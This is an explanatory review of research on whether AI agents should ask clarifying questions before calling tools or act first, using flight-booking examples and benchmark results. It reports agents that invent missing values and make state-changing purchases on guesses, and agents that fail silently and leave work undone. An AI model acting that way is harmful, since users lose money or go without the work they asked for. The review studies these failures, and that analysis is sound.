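# Asking clarifying questions first versus acting first in interactive tool-use tasks

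## What asking first and acting first mean

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and exchanging messages with a user. A tool call is one request to a program, such as a flight search, a database update or a terminal command. Users often leave something out of their requests. The agent can then question the user before calling any tools (asking first), or start calling tools and deal with the missing information later (acting first). Most research on incomplete requests measures whether agents ask at all and how much the answers help, but little of it measures how much the order of asking and acting matters.

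Suppose a traveller writes "Book me a flight from Chicago to Philadelphia on May 26" and does not say whether the fare or the arrival time matters more. A turn here consists of the user's message and everything the agent does up to and including its reply. An ask-first agent uses the first turn to ask whether she wants the cheapest fare or a particular arrival time. In the second turn, she answers that she has to land before noon, and the agent searches, finds a morning flight at $310 and asks whether to book it. In the third turn, it books the flight.

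An act-first agent searches straight away. It finds an evening flight at $140 as well as the morning one, describes both and asks the traveller which she prefers. It books in the second turn. This saves a turn, and the question is better because it includes real prices. But an agent that searches, buys the $140 ticket and reports the job done has also acted first, and the traveller then has to write back to complain.

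An agent asks first if it asks the user at least one clarifying question before its first tool call, and acts first if it makes at least one tool call before any clarifying question. A clarifying question is one meant to obtain information the task needs. Requests for permission, such as "Shall I go ahead?", are a borderline case. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts them as clarification, so its asking rates include more than questions about missing facts.

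### Searches and purchases

Acting first can mean running a harmless search or making a purchase, and an argument for the first does not justify the second. A search is a read-only call, which fetches information, while a purchase is a state-changing call, which alters something. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent in its simulated airline six tools of each kind. It also gives the agent a written policy that requires it to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes any booking. An agent that obeys the policy can look things up before it speaks to the customer but cannot buy anything until the customer agrees. Under the same policy, a booking can become harder to undo with time. The agent may cancel any unflown booking within 24 hours of purchase, but after that only if the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance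 covers the reason. Our traveller could therefore reverse the $140 mistake on the day it was made, but may be unable to recover the money by the weekend.

*CoVe* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a method for training tool-using agents, formalizes the agent's choice. The hidden state consists of the user's intent *u* and the state of the environment *e*. At each step *t*, the agent sees the history so far and either makes a tool call, which queries or modifies the environment, or sends a message to the user (*A* = *A*(tool) ∪ *A*(resp)). In this model, a search mostly reveals *e* and a question mostly reveals *u*, so one often cannot replace the other.

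In a sample airline task from Barres and colleagues, the customer and the agent each lack some information. The customer wants the same flight she booked for May 10 but does not know its number. She also wants to bring a companion, but will drop him if the total goes above $500. The flight number is in the reservations database, so asking her for it wastes a turn. The $500 limit is only in her instructions, so the agent cannot find it by searching.

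### What an agent can do about a gap

The agent can ask the user, look up the missing fact, pick a value without saying so, or pick a value and tell the user which one it picked. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, sorts their responses into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no recognition of the gap. The last category reasonably combines agents that noticed the gap but didn't mention it with agents that never noticed it, since the two look the same from outside. Stating an assumption lets the user correct it, which helps much more after a search than after a non-refundable purchase.

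An agent can also stop. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on vague instructions for running software systems, distinguishes between stopping to ask, deferring and refusing. Refusals were negligible. When agents stopped, they either asked a question that could recover the missing fact or failed silently, leaving the task undone, so inaction doesn't necessarily show caution.

In most of these experiments, a second language model simulates the user and holds the missing information. Barres and colleagues instruct theirs to reveal facts progressively and to wait until the agent asks for them. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) runs the same tasks with an expert and a non-expert user. The expert gives clearer and fuller information, so how incomplete a request is depends partly on which user is simulated. In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues,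 2026), the agent reaches the user through a tool named ask_user. Every question is then technically a tool call, but it should count as a question for the ask-first and act-first labels.

Simulated users also make mistakes. Human annotators checked 100 airline conversations for Barres and colleagues and found user errors in 47 of them, including 13 in which the error made the task impossible to complete. Some failures that seem to come from an agent's bad questioning may therefore come from the simulated user's errors.

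### What can be missing

Pu and colleagues identified four kinds of missing information by studying how agents failed on 33 office tasks. The flight examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Missing | What the agent cannot tell | Example from Pu and colleagues | A flight version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." | "Sort out my Philadelphia trip": book, change or cancel? |
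| Constraint | Limits, thresholds, rules | "Book a reasonable flight." | The highest acceptable fare |
| Input | Which source, file or record to use | "Use the latest dataset." | "The same flight as last time," with several past bookings on file |
| Context | Background knowledge the request relies on | "Send the report to the team." | "The usual rules apply": whose travel policy? |

The opening request lacks a constraint. Huang and colleagues use a slightly different scheme. They count inputs as part of context and separate missing information from ambiguous information. In their example, the original task is to give a precise count of the lines in a file. The goal becomes ambiguous if the user asks for "a suitable summary" instead, and missing if the user names the file but doesn't say what to produce.

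Not every gap deserves a question. To decide which details to remove from a request, Pu and colleagues have a language model score each one for criticality (does the task fail if the agent gets this wrong?) and guessability (could the agent recover it?), using only 0, 0.5 or 1. The priority of a detail is

criticality × (1 − guessability).

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent has to be told. The name of an input file is just as critical, but the agent could find it by listing the folder, so it scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A model estimates these values before any agent has tried the task.

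Pu and colleagues then run agents on each cut-down request several times and label it by what happens:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails without the missing fact. In the flight case this could be a companion's date of birth, which the airline requires and no record holds.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end in different states. An agent that books the cheapest flight on one run and the earliest on the next would produce this.
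- **Benign:** the runs all end in the same successful state, because the agent reliably infers the fact. A payment card is an easy inference if the customer has only one on file.

They also discard cuts that create a new task. Removing the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a complete request for all users, so an agent that fulfils it has made no mistake.

The labels depend on the agents tested as well as the requests. A task is "outcome-critical" if particular models failed it in a small number of runs. On one set of 50 such tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each later solved 14% without asking anyone. Some of these tasks could become benign with a stronger model if the missing fact is discoverable. If only the user knows the fact, a stronger model can make a better guess but cannot find the answer. Papers also define "divergent" differently. *Ask Early, Ask Late,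 Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reuses some of the same tasks but defines the term as output that is valid but unintended.

### The recurring test environments

Much of the evidence comes from five benchmarks, and only two of them had a user to question from the start.

τ²-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with 50, 115 and 114 tasks. The agent follows a written policy, talks to a simulated user and passes or fails on checks such as the final state of the database. In the telecom tasks the user has tools too, and the agent has to talk them through fixing their own phone.

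*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) resembles a phone assistant, with 1,032 scenarios built around 34 tools for things like messages, contacts and reminders. It scores each run on "milestones", events that must happen, and "minefields", events that must not. One category of scenario opens with an ambiguous or incomplete request, which the simulated user can clarify.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find and combine unfamiliar tools. Its 1,000 tasks draw on 220 tools on 36 real servers, which agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface for connecting models to software. An answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit on a list of factual claims. Each task is a single message, and nobody is available to answer the agent's questions.

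*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm with a code repository, file storage and chat. It sets 175 tasks and awards partial credit at checkpoints. Agents can message simulated colleagues, but the tasks should be clear enough that a human worker would not need further instructions from the user.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) consists of 1,865 programming problems from 41 code repositories. The agent submits a code change, and automated tests check whether it works. People rewrote the problem descriptions and added explicit requirements to remove ambiguity.

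MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro therefore start out complete, and later researchers create any gaps by removing information. Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete variants this way, of which 121 were outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The method gives good experimental control because the researchers know exactly what is missing and that an answer exists. But it also makes the user unusually helpful, since real people sometimes don't know the answer.

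### How pass@k counts success

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so many studies report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Say an agent books the right flight in one of four attempts. Of the four ways to pick three attempts, one misses the success, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, while pass@1 is only 0.25. Researchers average the figure over all tasks.

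Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, so it overstates how well guessing works for a user who gets only one attempt. If three flights fit the request and the agent picks one at random each time, it satisfies the traveller a third of the time, but its pass@3 is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70. A stricter measure, pass^k, requires all *k* attempts to succeed. Huang and colleagues compare two agents that both succeed in a third of their runs. The first succeeds once in three tries on every task, so its pass@3 is 1 and its pass^3 is 0. The second succeeds every time on a third of the tasks and never on the rest, so it scores one third on both measures.

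### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Some studies compare the same model with and without permission to ask. Pu and colleagues do this by adding or removing the ask_user tool, and most of their models solve more tasks with it. This shows that the answers are useful, but not that agents should ask first, because an agent with the tool may use it at any point. When Gulati and colleagues gave agents such a tool on tasks from TheAgentCompany, the first question came on average 43% of the way through the run for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Going by those averages, any benefit from being allowed to ask comes largely from questions asked partway through the run.

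Huang and colleagues, whose October 2026 runs use newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimate the benefit of asking without answering any questions. They replace the score of each run that asked with the same system's average score on the complete request. If the system solves the complete version in two runs out of three, a run that asked counts as 0.67. The estimate assumes a perfect answer and ignores when the question came, so it also can't show whether the order of asking and acting matters.

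Other evidence compares different models. In a ToolSandbox task about finding a reminder, Chong and colleagues report that mistral-nemo called tools in its first turn and then asked, while gpt-5 asked before calling any. Both made the same final progress, but mistral-nemo scored higher on a measure that rewards making progress early. However, this is a single task, and the models differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

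A direct comparison of asking first and acting first would keep the model and task the same and change only the timing of the clarification. Gulati and colleagues come closest to this. They tested four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2) on 84 incomplete tasks. They turned off the ask_user tool and inserted the missing fact as a user message at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected length of the run. Apart from run-to-run noise, any difference between those conditions comes from timing.

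Even so, the agents in that experiment receive the fact without asking for it, so the design leaves out the risk of a badly chosen question and the burden of interrupting someone. In a run of 20 actions, the fact is inserted at action 2 at the earliest, when the agent may already have made a tool call. The control condition, in which the agent gets the complete request at the start, is the closest equivalent to having a question answered before any action. A direct test would give one model the same tasks and the same user twice, once told to ask before its first tool call and once told to make a read-only call before its first question.

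## The case for asking first

Supporters of asking first point out that when a tool needs a value the user didn't give, the agent makes one up. Its later steps build on the invented value, so somebody has to redo the job because of a mistake that one question could have prevented.

Suppose the traveller to Philadelphia also wants a rental car and a hotel. An agent that assumes she wants the lowest fare picks the $140 evening flight, reserves a car for 9 p.m. and tells the hotel to expect a late arrival. When she explains that she must land before noon, the agent has to change all three. *HiL Bench*, a benchmark of when agents turn to a person for help, compares an agent with an experienced engineer, who asks before committing if the wrong choice would waste hours of work. Almeida, Dasari and colleagues write in *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* that an early error in a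 run can lead to a wrong patch and wasted computation.

There is strong evidence that agents guess, less evidence about how much harm the guesses cause, and very little about whether agents need to ask before making any tool calls.

### Agents that invent the missing value

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the early observation that models "tend to arbitrarily generate the missed argument". An argument is a value that a tool call requires, such as the city in a weather lookup. They attribute this habit to models learning by predicting the next piece of text, which would push a model to fill in a missing value with something plausible. They may be right, but their experiments can't show whether this is the cause, because every model they tested learned that way.

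To see what people leave out, researchers showed 10 volunteers 100 real web services and collected 1,000 requests. Of the faulty requests, 56.0% lacked key information ("Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time), 17.3% contained an error, 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3% could refer to more than one thing. These are percentages of the faulty requests, not of all requests.

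Wang and colleagues then took 200 clear requests from an existing collection and damaged them by hand in the same four ways. The resulting benchmark, Noisy ToolBench, pairs each damaged request with the question an agent should ask and the answer it should get. Their remedy, Ask-when-Needed, is a prompt that adds a check before each tool call. The model compares the request with the tool's documentation, asks for any missing arguments and makes the call only when it has them all. This is close to a rule of asking first, but because the check repeats before each call, a question can come up after earlier calls have run.

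The experiment compares each model with and without the Ask-when-Needed prompt. On requests that lacked key information, GPT-4o asked the expected question in 52% of cases with an ordinary reasoning prompt and in 90% with Ask-when-Needed, but the share of tasks it finished rose only from 34% to 36%. The reasoning model o3-mini, from early 2025, never asked unless the prompt told it to. With Ask-when-Needed, it asked the expected question 78% of the time and finished 52% of the tasks instead of 16%.

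Asking first can reduce wasted steps. Wang and colleagues also ran each model with a search procedure that tries alternative routes through the tools. With this procedure, Ask-when-Needed cut GPT-4's average on requests with key information missing from 84 steps to 10, and DeepSeek-V3's from 59 to 16. But only three of the eight models saved steps with the search procedure, and with the ordinary reasoning prompt six of the eight took more steps, since a question is itself a step. Asking saves a lot of work when an agent would otherwise keep trying tools, but none when it would stop after a wrong call or two.

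Newer agents still guess when instructions are unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* covers 69 families of operations tasks and varies how vague the instruction is while keeping the environment and the correct action fixed. The agents ran in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode in mid-2026. Most of their actions on the wrong target came from instructions that left the target unclear. Hints that a mistake would do wide damage had only a weak effect.

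In an example from *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a user asks a coding model to "organize" a list. CodeLlama-70B sorted it by ID in ascending order without asking, while GPT-5 Coder asked whether to sort it and in which direction. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a practitioner's summary, reports that the baseline solved 8.94% of the 750 problems that Li and colleagues made ambiguous on the first attempt, compared with 89.02% when the same problems were clear. The gap is about as wide as it could be because these are short, self-contained exercises with no project files to consult.

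### Removing facts and offering them back

In February 2026, Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, published the fullest test of how much answers to clarifying questions help. To build the tasks, they have Gemini 3 Flash mark the removable details in a complete request and score each for how critical and how guessable it is. The model then rewrites the request without one or two of them, either deleting a detail or replacing it with a vague or generic phrase. In one office task, the user wants the header cells of a spreadsheet in sky blue (#87CEEB) and all values horizontally centred. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". The version with deletions includes the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which no real user would write and which makes it fairly obvious that something is missing.

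On 233 underspecified office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 30% when details were deleted and 19% when they were replaced with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase like "the file" leads the agent to make a confident wrong guess, while it may notice a detail that is missing entirely. All 285 variants they released use deletion, the milder change.

They chose tasks that agents could do when no information was missing. From MCP-Atlas, they kept the 222 tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts, made three variants of each, and sampled 100 of the variants. They applied a similar criterion to SWE-Bench Pro and took another 100 variants from it. Full success is rare on TheAgentCompany, so they used 13 tasks on which agents earned at least half the checkpoints on average, and made 85 variants of them. They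 then used trial runs to sort the variants into outcome-critical, divergent and benign.

In the main experiment, each model tried each variant three times without the ask_user tool and three times with it. The simulated user has access to the original request but answers only questions about the removed details, and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. The table shows pass@3 without the tool, pass@3 with it, and the share of trials in which the agent used it.

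| Model | MCP-Atlas | Asked | TheAgentCompany | Asked | SWE-Bench Pro | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 → 78% | 73% | 31.8 → 38.9% | 48% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 → 74% | 97% | 33.8 → 40.3% | 87% | 69 → 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 → 71% | 73% | 29.4 → 35.3% | 79% | 79 → 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 → 72% or 77% | 63% | 31.7 → 36.5% | 18% | 69 → 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 → 65% | 50% | 31.8 → 36.0% | 32% | 73 → 72% | 0% |

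Pu and colleagues report two gains for Gemini 3 Pro on MCP-Atlas, 26 points in their main results and 31 in a breakdown by type of missing information. The difference seems to come from the 50 outcome-critical tasks, where they report 52% with the tool in one place and 62% in another. That 10-point gap amounts to five tasks, which account for the whole discrepancy.

On MCP-Atlas, every model gained more than 20 points. The gains on TheAgentCompany were about 4 to 7 points, but those tasks were hard even when fully specified, with pass@3 between 54% and 69%, so a missing fact was often not the only obstacle. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and gained 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, but it had less to gain because it solved 45% of the 31 outcome-critical coding tasks with nobody to ask, while GPT-5.2 solved none.

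None of the models got back to 100% on MCP-Atlas, but part of the shortfall comes from how Pu and colleagues picked the tasks. They kept only tasks that three of the models had already solved, which guarantees those models a perfect score on the complete versions. On a fresh attempt, the models would probably have failed some of these tasks even with nothing missing.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the outcome-critical tasks. On MCP-Atlas, asking raised Opus 4.5 from 14% to 70% on those tasks, from 73% to 77% on divergent tasks and from 90% to 100% on benign ones. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 76% on outcome-critical tasks and from 53% to 63% on divergent ones, but fell from 95% to 85% on benign ones. There are only 20 benign tasks, so each model's change there amounts to two tasks. Asking also helped more when more details were missing. Opus 4.5 gained 13 points from asking when one detail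 was removed and 42 when two were.

### What each question was worth

An agent can gain a lot and still be a nuisance. Pu and colleagues therefore calculate a gain per question, dividing the points gained by the number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 trials and raised its average checkpoint score by 23.3 points:

23.3 / 186 ≈ 0.13 points per question.

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points in pass@3 on MCP-Atlas from asking clarifying questions. GPT-5.2 asked far more questions, so its gain per question was smaller, at 0.07 points compared with 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5.

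The ratio favors agents that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest figure in the study, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of trials and gained 4.8 points. GPT-5.2 gained 6.5 points there at 0.04 per question, and many users would accept more questions to get the extra completed tasks. The ratio also counts every question as equally annoying. Pu and colleagues leave valuing the user's time to later work.

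They added a note about the user to Sonnet 4.5's instructions and reran the MCP-Atlas tasks to test how the agent behaves when told that time is valuable.

| What the note told the agent | Questions | Checkpoint gain | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | +23.3 | 0.13 |
| The user is sitting with you, waiting to answer | 266 | +25.6 | 0.09 |
| The user is doing other work but can answer | 241 | +23.8 | 0.10 |
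| The user is very busy; interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | +16.7 | 0.13 |

The gain per question fell quickly as the agent asked more, which the averages don't show. With no note at all, the agent asked 62 more questions than with the very busy user and gained 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question. With the user who sits waiting, it asked another 80 and gained only 2.3 more points, or about 0.03 per question. This is much stronger support for asking about the things that matter than for asking about everything. The agent also cut back in roughly sensible places, asking 0.99 questions per trial on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign tasks with the very busy one.

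### Coding agents told to ask before they start

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, come closer to testing an actual rule of asking first. Their benchmark, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming issues that people had checked for completeness. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary. An agent then worked under one of three conditions:

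- **Full:** it gets the original issue and has no user to ask.
- **Hidden:** it gets only the summary and has no user to ask.
- **Interaction:** it gets the summary and a simulated user who knows the full issue. The prompt makes questions compulsory and tells the agent to ask them as its first step, in at most three exchanges.

All six models resolved significantly more issues in the Interaction condition than in the Hidden condition, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 39.6% of issues and Claude Haiku 3.5 resolved 26.8%, up to 80% of their scores with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 41.8%, but that was only 61% of its score with the full issue. The simulated user also had access to the developers' discussion and the names of the files that needed changing, so an agent could get more information by asking than the summary had left out. This inflates the gain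 somewhat.

This study also has some of the better evidence on wasted work. Without a user to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried one solution after another. The runs cost so much that Vijayvargiya and colleagues did only 100 of the 500. But guesses sometimes work. In an issue about how to read two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder used its knowledge of web standards to guess correctly what the user wanted. These issues are public, so a model may also have seen some of the answers in training.

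In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a cut-down version of the same issues and varied which agent decides to ask. In one setup, a single agent checks for missing information at every turn, and in another, one agent checks for gaps while a second writes the code. They also describe a compulsory version, in which they tell the agent in the prompt that the issue is incomplete and require it to ask a question before executing anything. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* also reports when the questions were asked.

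| Arrangement (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | When it asked | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No user | Never | 54.8% |
| One agent, asks if it sees a gap | 43.9% of questions late in the run | 61.2% |
| Two agents, one watching for gaps | 41.8% early, 43.4% midway | 69.4% |
| Question compulsory before any execution | 97.6% early | 70.4% |
| Full issue, no gap to ask about | – | 70.8% |

At face value, this is the best published support for asking first, though the arrangements differ in more than timing. The compulsory question brought the agent within half a point of its score on the complete issue, and the arrangement that asked late did much worse. But in the compulsory version the agent is told outright that something is missing, which a real user seldom does, and the two-agent version has an extra agent whose only job is to notice missing information. The two-agent version spread its questions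 over about the first two-thirds of the run and still finished only one point behind, or five issues out of 500.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Edwards and Schuster give 70.8% for the full issue in a comment accompanying the paper, but *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, which covers the June 2026 revision, assigns the 70.4% to the full issue. If the latter is correct, the compulsory version has no known score and the comparison with it is no longer valid.

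The two-agent version asked no questions on 31.2% of the issues. It resolved 76.9% of these, compared with 77.6% for the agent with no user, so requiring a question there would not have helped. On the remaining issues, the published figures imply that the resolution rate rose from about 44% with no user to 66% with the two-agent version. Asking more did not obviously help. In the same setup, Kimi K2.6 asked on 87% of issues, with an average of 8.71 questions, and resolved 69.4% overall, the same share as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked on 68.8%, with an average of 3.06 questions. However, *CONTRA* (2026), which tests clarification methods with newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, reports that Edwards and Schuster's two-agent approach often misses necessary questions.

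### Whether the question has to come first

Most of this evidence compares an agent that can get answers with one that can't, on tasks with a needed fact deliberately removed, so it doesn't show when an agent should ask. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in every trial that contained a question. It flagged the quality of the questions in 45% to 97% of these trials, depending on the agent, and their timing in at most 4%. A model's opinion is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that late questions were ruining the trials.

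They also tried different working styles with GPT-5.2 on TheAgentCompany. One prompt had the agent write a plan before doing anything, and another had it act and then assess its own work. On the 40 outcome-critical variants, with a user available, the planner reached a pass@3 of 18.4% and the agent that acted first reached 17.9%. The planner asked questions in more trials, but its score was only 0.5 percentage points higher, a difference of less than one task.

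Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the Claude Sonnet models as exploring the code first, even when the prompt demanded questions first, and then asking only about what they couldn't find there. This took about four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away and used six. It resolved slightly more issues than Claude Sonnet 4 (46% against 41.8%), but many other differences between the models could explain that. Gulati and colleagues ran a better test, in which they inserted the same fact at different points in a run.

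The argument also assumes that corrections take more work the later they come, which is plausible, but the evidence from coding is mixed. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), an account of research on coding sessions, reports that late requirements disrupted 1.19 times as much existing work as early ones, but the confidence interval (0.87 to 1.64) includes no difference. An analysis chosen after the fact, limited to cases with complete follow-up, gave a ratio of 1.48 (1.10 to 1.99).

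The value of an opening question also depends on how often real requests lack a fact that matters, which these benchmarks don't measure because their makers set the rate. Pu and colleagues chose to make half of the MCP-Atlas variants outcome-critical. If instead 10% of requests were outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 60% benign, and the small changes on benign tasks were treated as noise, the same results would give Opus 4.5 a gain of about 7 points and GPT-5.2 about 9, rather than 31 and 32. Vijayvargiya and colleagues went further and told GPT-4o to summarize issues so that an agent could not solve them from the summaries. They found that issues people had really left vague contained more code, error messages and other clues than these summaries did.

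Real requests have gaps. *SWE-RPG and the Requirement Clarification Bottleneck* (2026) describes a benchmark of 163 tasks from 31 production code repositories, in which the most common cause of failure was that agents missed requirements the issue never stated. Agents may be able to recover some of those requirements from the code without asking.

An opening question also doesn't solve every problem that arises when information comes in pieces. Scale Labs tested newer models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on programming tasks in which a simulated user reveals the requirements over several turns. The best models solved about 25% of these tasks, compared with roughly 50% when they got everything in one message. The strongest models started well from vague instructions and continued until the user had revealed every requirement. Their failures came from writing code too eagerly, forgetting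 earlier requirements and making technical mistakes.

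## The case for acting first

Supporters of acting first accept that requests leave out details, but argue that an agent can often find out what is missing by doing something harmless. A search changes nothing and the user can throw away a draft, but both give her something to correct. The traveller to Philadelphia may not know how much she cares about landing before noon until she sees that it costs $170 more.

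Advocates of acting first also argue that questions burden the user. She may have turned to other work after sending the request, so a question either interrupts her or goes unanswered while the agent waits. She also may not know the answer. Someone who reports that a website is broken can describe what is on the screen, but probably can't say which part of the program caused the problem.

### What developers tell agents to do

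OpenAI's current advice is close to a rule of acting first. *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its newest models as of December 2026, offers developers text to put in an agent's instructions, including the line "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". Under this text, the agent should stop to clarify only if the scope changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user has a decision to make, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. These exceptions are broad enough that two developers could follow the same text and disagree about whether to ask. For example, the choice between a cheap flight and an early one could easily count as the user's decision.

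In the sample instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the agent finishes the work it already has authority to do before it asks clarifying questions, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". For example, an agent updating a website would make all the changes and check with the user just before publishing. The agent doesn't need permission for reversible or read-only actions.

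OpenAI wrote these instructions partly to keep GPT-6 Astra from stopping when the user expects it to continue. The company says the model is more likely than earlier ones to ask a question instead of making an assumption. Developers can adjust the instructions to give the model more or less independence. The guide doesn't compare results with and without the instructions, so it shows what OpenAI recommends but not what works best.

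OpenAI's older advice gave more equal weight to asking and acting. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) suggested that a model facing an ambiguous question either ask one to three precise questions or present two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. By spring 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* included sample text for a task-focused assistant that began "Prefer making progress over stopping for clarification". This applied only when the request was clear enough to attempt.

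Anthropic puts more weight on asking. It trains Claude "to ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks" and encourages other developers to do the same, according to its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). In a separate article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic argues that an agent can only do what users want if it knows when to stop and ask. But neither passage requires the agent to ask before its first tool call, so it could gather information first and still follow Anthropic's advice.

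Newer software also reduces the need to choose between asking and acting. With a suitable tool, GPT-6.2 can send the user a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent could ask the traveller about arrival times and look up hotels while it waits. Users can also send GPT-6 a correction while it is working, which makes a wrong start easier to fix.

### What extra turns cost the agent

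When a model asks a clarifying question, the answer arrives in a later turn, and language models do worse when information comes in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests, covering Python functions, database queries, calls to programs, arithmetic problems, table captions and document summaries. They split each instruction into "shards" that hold one piece of information each. In one arithmetic problem, the first shard contains the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later shards give the facts that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that 2 melt every 15 minutes and that he wants 60.

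Each of 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked under three conditions:

- **Full:** the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the shards in one message, as a list.
- **Sharded:** a simulated user who reveals at most one shard per turn.

The comparison therefore gives the same model the same information in different ways. With ten runs per instruction and condition, it took more than 200,000 conversations. Scores on the concatenated version were 95.1% of those on the full version, so the rewording had little effect. Scores on the sharded version were 39% lower on average. Laban and colleagues also quote averages of 90% and 65%, which would be a fall of only 28%, but their results across all six kinds of task work out to 39%.

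Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of each instruction, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. In sharded conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but their bad runs were much worse. In a smaller test on 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with only two shards.

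A clarifying question and its answer make a two-turn conversation, so supporters of acting first can cite this result as a drawback of asking. Supporters of asking first can also cite the experiment, because models scored lower when they answered early. On the code and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted a complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues attribute the difference to guesses in the early answers, which the model fails to drop when the user contradicts them.

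This second finding is weaker because nobody instructed the models to wait, and the conversations with early answers may have differed in other ways. Waiting until the end also didn't always help, since OLMo-2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower when they first answered in the last fifth of the conversation than in the fifth before it.

The 39% loss is also weak evidence on whether asking is better than acting. An agent with an incomplete request can't choose the full condition, because the user hasn't supplied all the information. The information comes in pieces whether the agent asks and gets the missing fact in the second turn, or acts and gets a correction then or later. The difference is in what the agent adds to the conversation in the meantime. A finished itinerary may contain several guesses about what the traveller wants, while a list of flights contains none. The experiment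 therefore gives more reason to avoid early finished answers than to avoid early searches.

The design also puts agents that ask good questions at a disadvantage, because an agent that asks for three facts at once gets only one. The user reveals one shard per turn. Scores partly recover when the user repeats the facts. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the full instruction and 59.1% in sharded conversations. It scored 76.6% when the user restated everything in a final message, and 65.3% when the user instead repeated all the earlier shards at every turn.

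### Newer models and coding agents

The effect persists in newer models. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues ran the full and sharded conditions on 627 instructions with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the two conditions was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Luna and Grok lost less than GPT-4o, which was also in the original study.

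They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies hurt its performance. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on calls to programs and fell by 0.133 on code. A likely reason is that an early program contains work the model can build on, while a wrong call mostly gives it an error to repeat. If so, the case for producing a draft first depends on the kind of task.

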